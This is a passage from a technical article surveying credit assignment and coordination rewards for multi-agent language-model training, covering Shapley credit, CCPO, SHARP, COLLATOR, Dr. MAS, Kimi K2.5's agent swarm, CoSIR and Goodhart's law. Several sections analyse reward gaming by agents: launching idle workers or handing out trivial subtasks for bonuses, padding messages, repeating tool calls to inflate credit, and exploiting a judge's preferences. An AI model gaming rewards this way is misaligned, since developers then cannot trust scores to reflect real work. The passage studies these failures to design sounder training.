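Take two agents. With nobody present the score is 0, A alone gets 0.5, B alone gets 0.2 and both together get 0.8.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds |
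|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B, then A | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The shares add up to the team's 0.8. Crediting each agent with the drop in the team's result when that agent is removed would give A 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and B 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. These add up to 0.9 because this method counts twice the 0.1 that the agents gain by working together.

The choice of credit rule matters more when agents can stand in for each other. Suppose either agent alone scores 0.8, and both together also score 0.8. If each agent's credit is the drop in score when it is removed, both get zero. The Shapley value gives them 0.4 each, because it must treat identical agents alike. This contradicts the argument by Yang and colleagues, who proposed dividing a team's score by Shapley value, that the rule leaves almost no credit for copying another agent's work. Whether that is a fault depends on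 whether the second agent merely copies the first or is a useful backup.

An exact Shapley calculation requires a score for every possible group of agents: four groups for two agents, 1,024 for ten and about 10³⁰ for the 100 sub-agents that Moonshot's orchestrator can direct. Sampling only some of the orders in which agents could join makes the number of runs manageable, but each order still requires up to one run per agent. Recent methods for language models mostly remove one agent at a time instead.

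### Removing one agent

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, train a Thinker that writes out its reasoning and a Solver that reads it and answers. For each problem, their method, CCPO, runs the pair four times and lets the Solver answer alone four times. The Thinker's credit in a run is

Δ = result of the pair − result of the Solver alone

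The Thinker earns +1 if the pair passes where the Solver alone fails, and 0 if both pass or both fail. CCPO then rescales these values and compares them within the problem, as GRPO does. Removing the Solver would leave no answer, so its reward instead mixes the pair's result with its own solo result, which also trains it to manage without the Thinker. The solo result counts for half when the Thinker has made no difference on average, and for less when the Thinker has helped on average.

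Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo result doesn't change the Thinker's expected update, because the solo result doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. They use this to show that the method adds no bias. It also means that, before rescaling, CCPO favours the same messages on average as the shared reward does. Any benefit to the Thinker has to come from less noise.

The proof for CCPO gives the conditions under which it has less noise than a plain shared reward, but GRPO already subtracts the group's average reward. Suppose the pair passes a problem 80 percent of the time and the Solver alone passes it 60 percent of the time. The average squared size of the signal, a rough guide to its noise, is 0.80 for the plain reward, 0.44 after subtracting a solo run and 0.16 after subtracting the group's average. Subtracting single solo runs can therefore make GRPO noisier. For example,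 if all four paired runs pass and two of the four solo runs fail, GRPO correctly gives the Thinker's four messages equal credit. CCPO rewards the two messages matched by chance with a failed solo run and penalises the other two.

CCPO's gains were modest. With GRPO, it beat the shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons across four models and five mathematics benchmarks. It led on MATH500 for every model, by 1.0 to 2.2 points. On AMC23, which has only 40 questions, the differences ranged from a 15-point gain to a 12.5-point loss. Li and colleagues ran each comparison once and didn't match the computation between methods, so the improvement could come from the Solver's mixed reward, the extra runs or luck.

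Removing the Thinker after CCPO training lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 61.0 to 56.4 percent for the smallest model, and by about 1.5 points for two others, so the Thinkers were not free-riding completely. But without the same test on teams trained with a shared reward, we can't tell whether CCPO reduced free-riding.

A companion method, SEPO, skips the solo runs and has the two agents grade themselves and each other. These grades can move an agent's reward by at most 0.2 from the verifier's +1 or −1, so favorable grades can't make up for a wrong answer. Its results were similarly mixed.

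*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) extends the removal test to a planner with several workers that search for information. Its method, SHARP, is named after the Shapley value, but in practice it hides one worker's contribution at a time and checks whether the final answer is still right. Each worker's reward combines the team's result, the worker's credit from this test and a score for making valid tool calls. The planner gets a share of its workers' average credit, with harmful workers counted as zero.

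With an 8-billion-parameter model, SHARP averaged 32.6 percent on four sets of research questions. MATPO, the best of the teams trained on a shared reward, averaged 30.8 percent, and a single agent trained with GRPO averaged 27.9 percent. The share of workers that harmed the result fell from 5.5 to 4.4 percent. SHARP also rewards valid tool calls, so individual credit may not account for all of its gain over MATPO.

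When SHARP hides a worker, it leaves the other agents' messages in place. If the planner has already repeated the worker's finding, the team can still use it, so the worker gets no credit for it. Two workers that confirm the same fact can both get zero, and so can the planner for asking twice. Under this rule, a second source appears to add nothing whenever the first source was right.

Individual comparisons are also very noisy. Suppose an agent raises the pass rate from 60 to 62 percent. In a single pair of independent runs, one with the agent and one without, the agent will look helpful 24.8 percent of the time, harmful 22.8 percent of the time, and irrelevant the rest of the time. The credit is correct on average, but a training step based on only a few comparisons will often change the agent's behavior in the wrong direction.

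### Editing one field of a plan

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLATOR*, apply the same idea to an orchestrator with fixed workers. Their orchestrator writes a complete plan that gives each worker a duty, a model size (7, 14 or 32 billion parameters) and a list of earlier outputs to read. GRPO would give every word of the plan the same advantage. COLLATOR also makes a copy of the plan with one change, choosing among three kinds:

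- deleting one link between workers
- replacing a tailored duty with the generic one for that role
- moving a worker to the next smaller model

It runs both plans and calculates

Δ*R* = reward of the original plan − reward of the edited plan

COLLATOR compares the original plan with a version in which one field has been edited. Training then makes the better plan's wording of that field more probable relative to the other wording. In the coding team described at the start, for example, COLLATOR might delete the coder's link to the test report. If the program then failed, that link would get the credit, rather than the planner's instructions or the choice of model. The method ignores reward differences below 0.01 and reuses the output of any worker the edit doesn't affect.

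Chen and colleagues compared orchestrators that started from the same supervised training.

| Training | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | AQuA (algebra) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 72.9% | 81.7% | 79.5% |
| With GRPO | 83.1% | 93.4% | 85.4% |
| With GRPO and edited plans | 84.3% | 94.3% | 86.2% |
| Change in worker tokens from adding edited plans | −15.5% | −10.2% | −31.7% |

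Most of the accuracy came from ordinary training on the result of the whole plan. Edited plans added about one percentage point, which on AQuA is two questions out of 254. The savings in computation are more convincing. Training used more tokens, about 8.9 million instead of 7.3 million, but that is reasonable for a system that will answer many questions. The extra signal needs careful weighting. When Chen and colleagues doubled its weight from 0.05 to 0.10, accuracy fell to 78.4, 87.3 and 77.6 percent, well below the results of training without it.

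COLLATOR's edits only simplify a plan, so they can show that an existing link is worth keeping, but they never test a link that the orchestrator left out. For example, if the orchestrator has stopped calling a tester, no edit brings the tester back. Editing one field at a time can also miss changes that help only when made together, such as adding the profiler and the tuner. If a plan already contained both, this method would credit both.

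### A separate average for each agent

A useful agent can also drop out because of the way training scales its rewards. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a team of three agents to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. A verifier agent calls a search agent if the team needs more evidence, or an agent that writes the answer if it has enough. When each agent had its own copy of a 7-billion-parameter model and was trained with GRPO, the team learned never to search. It averaged 28.0 percent on seven sets of questions, while a single agent trained to search averaged 42.1 percent.

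Feng and colleagues trace the failure to GRPO's use of one average and one spread for the whole team. Suppose the team passes seven of eight runs on a question. The search agent acted in only two of them, including the one that failed, perhaps because the verifier calls it when things are going badly. GRPO gives its work an advantage of +0.38 in the passing run and −2.65 in the failing one. Feng and colleagues show that the average squared size of an agent's updates grows roughly in proportion to

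[σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²] ÷ σ²

where μ and σ are the team's average reward and spread, and μₖ and σₖ are those of the runs in which agent *k* acted, counting a run once for every time it acted. In this example the ratio is about 3.6, so the search agent's updates are typically almost twice as large as they would be at a ratio of 1.

Dr. MAS compares each agent only with its own record:

advantage = (reward − μₖ) ÷ σₖ

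The search agent's advantages become +1 and −1. With this change, the team kept searching and averaged 43.8 percent. Using each agent's own average with the team's spread gave 39.1 percent, while using each agent's own spread with the team's average gave 42.9 percent. The spread sets the scale of the updates, so that scale mattered most.

In this case, training eliminated a contribution worth more than 15 points on the score it was maximising, and a small correction restored it without extra runs. Such a complete failure may be uncommon, since the gain was only one to two and a half points in the other three search settings. Feng and colleagues report an overall improvement of 15.2 percent on the search tasks, which shrinks to 4.8 percent without the team that stopped searching. Dr. MAS also doesn't distinguish an agent that helps from one that doesn't, since both still receive the team's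 result. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that credit assignment across agents and turns remains unsolved.

### Credit and blame for single messages

An agent that helps overall may still send useless messages. Yang and colleagues propose to divide credit further, down to single messages. For a successful run, they calculate each agent's Shapley value and have a judging model label each of its messages +1 if it furthers the agent's contribution, 0 if it makes no difference and −1 if it works against it. If agent *i* sent *k* messages, a message with label *s* receives

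φᵢ × [1/*k* + λ(*s* − average label)]

where λ, at most 0.5, sets how much the labels matter. Suppose agent B from the earlier example, with its credit of 0.25, sent a fault report (+1), a repetition (0) and a false alarm (−1). With λ at 0.5, they get about 0.21, 0.08 and −0.04, which again add up to 0.25. For an agent that does harm overall, φᵢ is negative, so the messages that further its contribution lose the most.

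To find out how the team would do without an agent, Yang and colleagues would replay the run up to that agent's first message and have the others continue from there. This avoids SHARP's problem with copied findings, because the remaining agents write new messages, but it takes much more computation.

A failed run has no credit to divide, so the proposed method searches for the message that first put the team off course and trains the responsible agent to prefer a corrected version. A judge checks whether the team was still on track halfway through, then halfway through the remaining part, and so on, which takes about six checks for a run of 64 messages. Later attempts at repair can still earn approval, but this conflicts with the search, because halving the run reliably finds the first error only if the team stays off course afterwards. If the tester rescued the program once before it failed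 for good, the search may find the second error instead of the first.

Yang and colleagues have not tested the scheme. It would also require learned graders, which final-answer checks were meant to avoid, though in successful runs a mistaken label can only shift credit among one agent's own messages.

### What better credit can't recover

These methods can recover uncredited contributions, and the search team is the clearest example. When a method works by comparison, the result depends on what replaces the missing agent. A tester may look valuable compared with having nothing in its place, but look like a wasted step compared with a second coder. Both comparisons are valid, but a designer deciding how to allocate a limited number of calls needs the one with the second coder.

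No credit rule can reward value that isn't measured, and more precise credit can even endanger it. When agents share a reward, one that only gives unscored warnings may survive for a long time because every agent is rewarded for a pass, whichever one earned it, but precise credit removes this protection.

COLLATOR's reward is the score for the answer plus 1.5 times an efficiency bonus, which runs from 0 to 1, minus a small penalty for every worker and link. Suppose one link lets the last worker see the tester's doubts. If deleting that link leaves the answer right and raises the bonus from 0.6 to 0.7, the plan's reward rises by at least 0.15. Training then makes that link less likely, whereas ordinary GRPO would have spread the signal over the whole plan.

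Errors in the verifier cause a similar problem. If the unit tests accept a common misreading of the exercise, removal tests will accurately identify the agents that lead the team towards that misreading and reward them for it. For this reason, a student experiment discussed later compares credit rules under a weak judge.

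## What happens when coordination itself is rewarded?

Developers can reward coordination directly, besides dividing up the final score, by giving extra points for delegating, planning well or sharing information. Moonshot did this when it trained an orchestrator that directs up to 100 sub-agents.

### An orchestrator that works alone

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's report on the model, describes a failure called serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does all the work itself even though it could delegate. The cause is similar to the trap of the profiler and the tuner. Suppose an orchestrator passes 60 percent of its tasks when it works alone. Early in training it divides tasks badly, so it passes only 50 percent when it delegates, although with practice it could pass 80 percent. A reward for the final answer then favours working alone, and the orchestrator stops delegating before it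 learns to do it well.

Moonshot trained only the orchestrator. The workers were frozen copies of the model from an earlier stage of training, and Moonshot treated their replies as part of the environment, like search results, when updating the orchestrator. It did this to avoid the credit problems and instability of training all the agents together. But frozen workers can't learn to write reports that suit the orchestrator.

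### Paying for delegation

To prevent serial collapse, Moonshot added two terms to the reward for the final result:

reward = λ₁ × *r*(parallel) + λ₂ × *r*(finish) + *r*(performance)

The first of the three reward terms gives the orchestrator credit for launching workers. On its own, it can lead to what *Kimi K2.5* calls spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator launches many workers without dividing the task usefully. The second term therefore rewards the share of workers that finish their subtasks. The third is the ordinary reward for the result.

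The table shows how these terms could change the orchestrator's incentives. The numbers are invented. The orchestrator gets a bonus of 0.15 for launching workers and up to 0.20 for subtasks that finish.

| What the orchestrator does | Result only | With launch bonus | With both bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Launches workers that never finish, then works alone | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
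| Hands out trivial subtasks, then works alone | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Delegates real work, unpractised (80% of subtasks finish) | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Delegates real work, practised (90% of subtasks finish) | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.13 |

The launch bonus rewards real delegation more than working alone, but it rewards launching idle workers even more. The completion bonus corrects that, but it doesn't deter trivial subtasks, because a worker told to reply "done" will nearly always finish.

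Moonshot lowers both weights to zero during training, so that the final policy is rewarded only for the result. In the example, practised delegation then wins by 0.80 to 0.60. But an orchestrator that has spent training handing out trivial subtasks hasn't practised real delegation, so it will go back to working alone when the bonuses disappear. Fading the bonuses too early can bring back serial collapse, while fading them too late teaches the orchestrator to delegate tasks that it should have done itself.

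The effect of fading the bonus also depends on whether the training method divides by the standard deviation of rewards within a group. Suppose all eight rollouts on a task pass and four of them earn a bonus of 0.001. GRPO does divide by it, so those four get an advantage of about +1 and the others about −1, as if half the group had failed. Moonshot's method subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a smaller bonus produces smaller advantages.

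### Counting only the slowest worker

Moonshot also limited how long a run could take, using a measure called critical steps. A run consists of stages, and in each stage the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or launches a group of workers in parallel. Only the slowest worker in each group counts:

critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest worker)

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to launch three workers, which need 12, 9 and 6 steps, and one more step to combine their findings. The run has 1 + 12 + 1 = 14 critical steps, although the team takes 29 in all. Dividing the same work evenly, with nine steps each, would reduce the critical steps to 11. A single agent doing all 27 steps in sequence would exceed a limit of 15, so the orchestrator would have to delegate to pass.

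Adding ten pointless workers that take five steps each raises the total steps to 79 but leaves the critical steps at 14. The measure gives the orchestrator no reason to launch them, but it doesn't penalize launching them.

The training tasks also encouraged parallel work. Moonshot wrote prompts that called for searching many independent sources, following several lines of reasoning, reading long documents or downloading many files. None of the prompts included instructions to work in parallel, but a single agent would have struggled to finish within the limits.

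### What the swarm gained

During training, accuracy and the degree of parallelism rose together. Moonshot then compared the team, which it calls Agent Swarm, with the same model working alone.

| Test | One agent | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| WideSearch (gathering many facts) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| BrowseComp (finding facts that are hard to locate) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| Moonshot's own test of large parallel tasks | 41.6 | 58.3 |

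The WideSearch figure is item-level F1, which combines the share of reported items that are correct with the share of correct items that the system found. (The introduction to *Kimi K2.5* gives 72.8 for the single agent.) The swarm reached a given F1 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent. The speedup was larger for harder targets, as one would expect if a single agent has to visit the sources one at a time.

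On BrowseComp, most of the swarm's gain may have little to do with coordination. A single agent that discarded old material when its working memory filled up scored 74.9, a gain of 14.3 points compared with the swarm's 17.8. The swarm's sub-agents have separate memories, which avoids the same memory problem. The swarm could also do far more work. Moonshot's announcement on the Kimi website lists BrowseComp limits of 15 steps for the orchestrator and 100 for each sub-agent.

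The main text of *Kimi K2.5* doesn't give the two weights, the schedule on which they fade or the results of training without them. It also doesn't report how often spurious parallelism occurred or how much the completion term reduced it. The comparison with a single agent shows that the finished team works well, but not whether the bonuses, the step limit or the choice of tasks prevented serial collapse.

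### Rewarding half of the job

*Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, March 2026) separates the parts of a coordination reward more clearly, although its experiment involves one model calling software tools instead of a team. The experiment trained Qwen3-8B to answer travel requests that need several calls in order. To price a rental car, for example, the model must look up the hotel's location, search for cars near it and then get the price of one.

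One part of the reward scores individual function calls. A call earns points for using the right function, the right kinds of inputs and the exact values, and for running without an error. The other part scores the sequence by measuring the share of required steps that the model takes after all their prerequisites. This score depends only on which functions the model called, not on the values it supplied.

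| Reward | Turns completed in order (%) | Required calls exactly right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single calls only | 32.2 | 15.3 |
| Sequence only | 37.5 | 37.6 |
| Both | 52.1 | 49.5 |

Before training, the model completed 37.5 percent of turns in order. Training on the sequence alone therefore did not improve that rate, and training on single calls alone made the model worse.

With the reward for single calls, nearly every call the model made was correct, but it lost the ability to carry out a sequence of calls. This may be because the reward averages over only the calls that the model makes, so looking up the hotel correctly and then stopping earns full marks. With the reward for sequence, the model called the right functions in the right order but supplied the wrong details. This reward gave full marks even to a search for cars on the wrong dates. During training, about 90 percent of the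 model's calls ran, but only about 52 percent matched the calls that the task required.

Cheng and colleagues trained and tested these versions on the same 100 requests, so the results show how each reward changed the model's behavior on familiar tasks. Gains on new requests were smaller. When they trained on artificial requests with both rewards, the best Qwen3-8B version's score rose from 34.4 to 36.4 percent on the full benchmark of 1,000 tasks, and several other versions' scores fell.

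### Rewards for usable plans

Some coordination rewards check only whether a plan can run. In *E³-Orch*, the orchestrator repeatedly sets an intermediate goal and writes a plan that assigns subtasks to workers and states which subtasks depend on which. The completeness reward is 1 if the plan is properly formatted and runs to a result, and 0 otherwise.

With this reward, 95.4 percent of plans could run, compared with 60.4 percent without it. Most failures came from faulty dependencies between subtasks, such as two that each wait for the other. Even without the reward, the orchestrator usually named a real worker because its prompt listed the workers, but it could not use a list to check whether a whole plan fitted together.

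A plan that can't run produces no result to score for accuracy or cost. The completeness reward increases the number of plans that run, so more plans can be compared on those two measures. It's also hard to fool because software checks it. But a plan can run and still consist of useless subtasks, and *E³-Orch* reports how this reward affects the validity of plans, not their accuracy.

*Uno-Orchestra* (Cui, Xie et al., 2026) uses a similar reward so that the orchestrator can learn from failed runs. A failed run can earn up to 0.10 for properly formatted plans, while a successful run earns between 0.9 and 1.0, with cheaper runs earning more. Only successful runs are rewarded for saving money, so the orchestrator gains nothing by making a failed run cheaper.

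However, the cap limits only the reward, not the advantage that training calculates from it. Suppose all eight runs on a task fail, and four of them earn 0.10 for well-formatted plans. Ignoring the method's smaller per-turn rewards, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Formatting then has as much influence as correctness would if half the runs had passed. If one run passes, the cap works as intended. That run gets an advantage of about +2.6, while well-formatted failures get −0.24 and badly formatted ones −0.56.

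Groups in which no attempt passed may have been common, because Cui and colleagues used this stage of training only for tasks that both their starting system and a stronger teacher had failed. Learning to write valid plans on such tasks is useful up to a point. The risk would be greater if the bonus rewarded something easier to fake, such as the number of messages.

*E³-Orch* avoids this problem by scaling each reward separately before combining them, with a weight of 1 for accuracy and 0.1 each for cost and completeness. Even when every plan for a task leads to the same result, the completeness reward keeps only a tenth of its full strength. Adding the raw rewards before scaling lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.0 points.

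### Rewards from a judging model

Software can't easily check whether a worker gave good advice, so some developers have another model judge it. Li, Ren and Yan (2026), in *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, compare two such methods. Park and colleagues introduced MAPoRL in 2025 to train models that debate a question over several rounds. A trained verifier scores both the answers and the discussion, with extra reward for messages that correct or persuade another agent. Park and colleagues found that the models learned to collaborate only when they were trained together. But with a bonus for corrections, agents can gain reward by leaving mistakes for each other to correct, unless a wrong answer in an early round loses them enough reward.

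Li, Ren and Yan's method, MAPPA, gives every action a score from 0 to 10. A large model, which they call a coach, assigns the score after reading the agent's role, its input, its action and the result of running its code. If one agent can't find a file because another never saved it, the coach can give the low score to the agent that should have saved it. The agents can therefore learn even when the whole run fails.

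On mathematics problems from the AIME, a team built from a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 49.2 to 66.7 percent. On data science tasks, where one agent prepares the data, another builds a statistical model and a third writes the predictions, the results rose and then partly fell back:

| Successful runs | Before training | After 11 passes through the tasks | After 21 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
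| Predicting categories | 43.8% | 56.2% | 43.8% |
| Predicting numbers | 62.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| All | 50.0% | 66.7% | 58.3% |

Before training, the coach gave scores 0.5 to 1.8 points higher on tasks that involved predicting numbers. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents learned to exploit this preference. The evidence is thin, because the late decline amounts to two of 16 runs from a single round of training. A flat preference also wouldn't be enough to explain the decline, because the agents don't choose their tasks, and extra points given to every action on a task cancel out of the average update. For the preference to matter, the coach would have to reward particular habits that help with numbers and hurt with categories, or judge one kind of work more accurately than the other.

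MAPPA's formula creates a clearer incentive to game the score. It credits each action with its own score plus the scores of all later actions, and no score is below zero. On a scale from 0 to 1, an agent that finishes its job in one excellent action receives 0.9 for it. If it spreads the job over five mediocre actions scored 0.5 each, the first receives 2.5. Repeating a tool call can therefore increase an agent's credit even if the coach gives the repetition a low score. MAPPA limits the three data science agents to three, five and two turns, which caps what they can gain from extra actions but doesn't remove the incentive to add them within those limits.

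Running a whole team to score each decision is expensive, so Tsang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Multi-Agent Orchestration*, train a grader called OrchRM to judge the orchestrator's decisions directly. It learns from pairs of better and worse examples, which they build from the intermediate products of earlier runs without human labels. The grader gives each example a score *s*, and training fits the scores to the formula

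chance that A is better than B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*s*A − *s*B))

When the grader scores one plan a point higher than another, the higher-scoring plan has a 73 percent chance of being better. With a two-point lead, the chance is 88 percent. Training the orchestrator with the grader took up to ten times fewer tokens because the workers didn't have to run. Using the grader to choose among several ways of organising a team raised accuracy by up to 8 percent. But training against the grader rewards the orchestrator for plans that resemble past winners, and unless the workers run, there's no immediate check on whether a new plan works.

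A judging model can also select training examples instead of assigning rewards. *DynaFlow* (2026) trains an orchestrator to imitate runs by a stronger model, at first using any run that followed the rules and ended in a correct answer. The resulting orchestrator still passed information badly between workers and sometimes steered them towards wrong answers with its own mistaken judgments. A judging model then selected the examples with better coordination for a second round of imitation. The judge's biases affect which examples the orchestrator copies, but the orchestrator doesn't get thousands of attempts to learn what the judge rates highly.

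### Paying for information

*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (October 2026), by Chen, Lin and colleagues (a different group from the one that developed COLLATOR), describes a method that gives messages a value that software can calculate. Two to four agents must choose the best of four options. A table rates each option as poor, average or good on five attributes, and the best option has the highest total. Each agent sees only part of it, so the agents have to tell each other what they know.

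After every message, a program works out how likely the right option is, given what each agent now knows. It adds up the results as

team surprisal = −sum over agents of log₂(probability of the right option)

A useful message lowers teammates' surprisal. Suppose one agent reports a rating that raises the probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for two teammates. Each teammate's surprisal falls from 2 bits to 1, so the message is worth 2 bits in total. The method, CoSIR, multiplies this total by 0.7, because teammates miss 30 percent of ordinary messages, and subtracts 0.01 for each statement.

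| What the agent writes | Reward |
|---|---|
| The new rating described above | 1.39 |
| The same rating again, when everyone has it | −0.01 |
| An invented rating | −0.05 or lower |
| A question whose true answer would be worth 2 bits | Up to 2 |
| A question about a rating it already has | −0.10 |

Agents also earn rewards for choosing sensibly and adding up the ratings correctly in private, so that they learn to use what others tell them.

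Under these rules, agents gain nothing from padding or lying. The one remaining gap is that a true statement never loses points for being misleading. Suppose one true rating lowers the probability a teammate gives the right option from 1/2 to 1/4, and another brings it back to 1/2. If the ratings are sent in separate messages, the first has no effect on the information reward and the second earns a full bit before the 0.7 is applied, although the teammate's probability ends up where it started. This would be hard to exploit deliberately, because an agent doesn't know the right option in advance.

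Chen, Lin and colleagues tested the trained models on seven other collaborative tasks, including combining documents and solving puzzles. They compared CoSIR with training in the same environment on the team's final result alone. The table shows the average score over the seven tasks.

| Model | Untrained | Final result only | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
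| Gemma-3-4B | 29.7 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

This is good evidence that agents rewarded for information can learn something they would not learn from a reward for the final result. Both versions were trained on the same kinds of problem, and the benefit carried over to tasks in ordinary language with no rating tables.

The messages changed less than one might expect from the scores. On one task, Qwen3-8B shared 74.3 percent of the facts that only one agent knew, up from 68.5 percent before training. Across three tasks and all three models, the share of conversations in which a judging model flagged an agent for ignoring a teammate's input fell from 26.3 to 22.8 percent. Agents needlessly repeated steps in about 85 percent of conversations both before and after training, and failures to recognise when to stop rose from 18.5 to 22.4 percent. These comparisons are with the untrained models, so they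 don't show whether training on the final result would have changed the messages in the same way.

CoSIR can calculate the value of a message only because the program has access to the whole table. No such table is available for open-ended tasks. Even within the training game, a sentence that states no rating has no information value of its own, so an agent would get no credit for pointing out an ambiguity in the scoring rule.

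### Can developers prevent gaming?

Every coordination reward turns the part of collaboration it measures into a proxy objective. Rewarding agents for delegation encourages pointless delegation, rewarding them for messages encourages padding, and rewarding them for a coach's approval encourages whatever the coach happens to like. Developers can limit the damage in several ways, which work best on different problems.

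A temporary reward suits collaboration that would raise the final score once the team learned to do it well. After the bonus ends, the higher score continues to reinforce the behaviour. This doesn't protect benefits that the score never measures. If developers rewarded the tester for warning about empty lists and then removed that reward, the warnings would again use tokens without earning anything. Preserving them would require a permanent reward, which agents could learn to game at any point in training.

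Giving the bonus only when the team succeeds protects better against padded messages than giving it every time. Suppose each passed task is worth 1 point, and a team passes 60 percent of its tasks with normal messages and 52 percent when it pads them to collect a bonus. If every padded run earns the bonus, padding raises the team's average reward once the bonus exceeds 0.08. If only successful padded runs earn it, the bonus has to exceed about 0.15, because 0.52 × 1.15 is just under 0.60. Padding that doesn't lower the pass rate still raises the average reward under either rule, and a success-only bonus gives no guidance to a team that never passes. Cui and colleagues therefore reward savings only after success and valid plans only after failure.

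The most attractive remedy is to choose tasks that a team can't solve without collaborating, because then the final score alone rewards collaboration. Moonshot's step limits do this for parallel work. In 45 percent of the tasks in CoSIR's game, every agent's ratings point to a wrong option, so no agent can identify the right one alone. Yet training on the final result of such tasks raised the average score on other tasks by only 0.2 to 1.6 points, compared with 3.5 to 4.5 points when the agents also earned rewards for information. The models had a reason to share what they knew, but they learned little from a single final result about which messages had helped.

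## When does further training on the score make the team worse?

Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart first stated in 1975, does not specify how the outcome people want changes once a score becomes a target. As training raises the score, that outcome may keep improving but more slowly, level off, or get worse, and only the last of these is over-optimisation in the strong sense.

A team can lose useful collaboration in all three cases. Suppose the coding team's true value is its pass rate plus the worth of the doubts that its tester reports. These figures are invented:

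| Stage of training | Pass rate | Worth of reported doubts | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Early | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| Middle | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| Late | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| Very late | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.83 |

The team reports fewer doubts from the start of training, but the true value doesn't fall until the last stage. A developer who stopped when the true value was highest would still have a team that reports about half as many doubts as the untrained one. The most heavily trained team reports no doubts, but it is still better than the untrained team.

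### Why the two values rise together and then separate

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this pattern with geometry. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The expected reward is a weighted sum of those frequencies, so every reward function has a direction in which the expected reward rises fastest. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, because the frequencies can't be negative and must fit the rules of the environment.

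Training on a proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction. While the policy is inside the solid, it can move freely in that direction, and the true value also rises as long as the angle between the proxy's direction and the true value's direction is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it can only move along that face. It then moves in the direction along the face that raises the proxy fastest, which may lower the true value.

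Limits on calls are one such constraint. Suppose a team divides a fixed number of extra calls between a second coder and a tester. Giving all the calls to the second coder raises the score by 3 units, and giving them all to the tester raises it by 1. For the user, the second coder is also worth 3, but the tester is worth 6 because its reports have uses that the score doesn't cover. The score's direction, (3, 1), and the user's, (3, 6), are 45 degrees apart.

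| Point in training | Budget spent on second coder | Budget spent on tester | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| Budget runs out | 65% | 35% | 2.30 | 4.05 |
| End | 100% | 0% | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Until the budget runs out, training increases calls to both the tester and the second coder. After that, it can raise the score only by moving calls from the tester to the second coder, and the true value falls by about a quarter. If the tester had been worth 2 to the user, the angle would have been 15 degrees and the true value would have risen throughout training. The true value falls in this later stage only when the angle is above about 27 degrees, the angle at which the two workers are worth the same to the user.

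To find out how common such declines are, Karwowski and colleagues trained agents in small simulated environments, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems. They drew pairs of random reward functions and blended each pair to make ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward. The true value fell at some point in 19.3 percent of the experiments, including tiny falls. Declines were more likely when the angle between the proxy and the true reward was wide and the optimisation was strong. This figure doesn't predict how often declines will occur with orchestrators, because developers write unit tests to track quality instead of drawing them at random.

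### Stopping before the decline

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop. Let θ be the widest angle that could separate the proxy from the true reward. Training should stop when

gain in proxy ÷ distance moved < sin(θ) × length of the proxy's arrow

In the budget example, the arrow (3, 1) has length 3.16, so with θ at 45 degrees the threshold is 2.24. The score gains 3.16 for each unit of distance until the budget runs out. After that it would gain only 1.41, which is below the threshold, so training stops there, at a true value of 4.05. This is the best point on this path, but spending the whole budget on the tester would have given a true value of 6. Early stopping can therefore prevent a decline without producing the team the user would have preferred.

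The rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but using it lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. It is designed to stop training as soon as the value under any reward function within the allowed angle might start to fall. If the developer allows for 45 degrees and the real angle is 15, training stops at a true value of 2.65, when the team could have reached 3.00.

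It also depends on θ being at least as wide as the real angle. Otherwise, the result can be as bad as training without the rule. The proof also assumes that the gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking, but breaking this assumption only lowers the reward somewhat and doesn't bring the decline back.

An orchestrator that writes its own instructions has too many possible actions for anyone to list, let alone measure how often each occurs. Karwowski and colleagues suggest approximating the frequencies from sample runs and estimating the angle from expert judgments of the true reward. But a developer who can get such judgments could also use them to compare saved versions of the orchestrator and keep the best one, without estimating the angle.

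### Why the largest errors matter most

How misleading a score is also depends on how its errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat a score as the true value plus an error and ask what happens when someone keeps only the highest-scoring candidates. This is selection from a fixed pool, which is simpler than training.

| True value | Error | Average true value as selection becomes stricter |
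|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | Keeps rising, with an ever weaker link to the score |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | Exponential (large errors quickly become rare) | Rises, then levels off |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | Power law (very large errors stay fairly common) | Rises, then falls back to where it began |

With exponential errors, raising an already high bar removes good and bad candidates in the same proportion, so the mix stays the same. The true value levels off at 0.90 if the average error is a tenth of the range of true values, and at 0.58 if it is as large as the whole range. With power-law errors, nearly every top score comes from a huge error, and good and bad candidates are about equally likely to have one.

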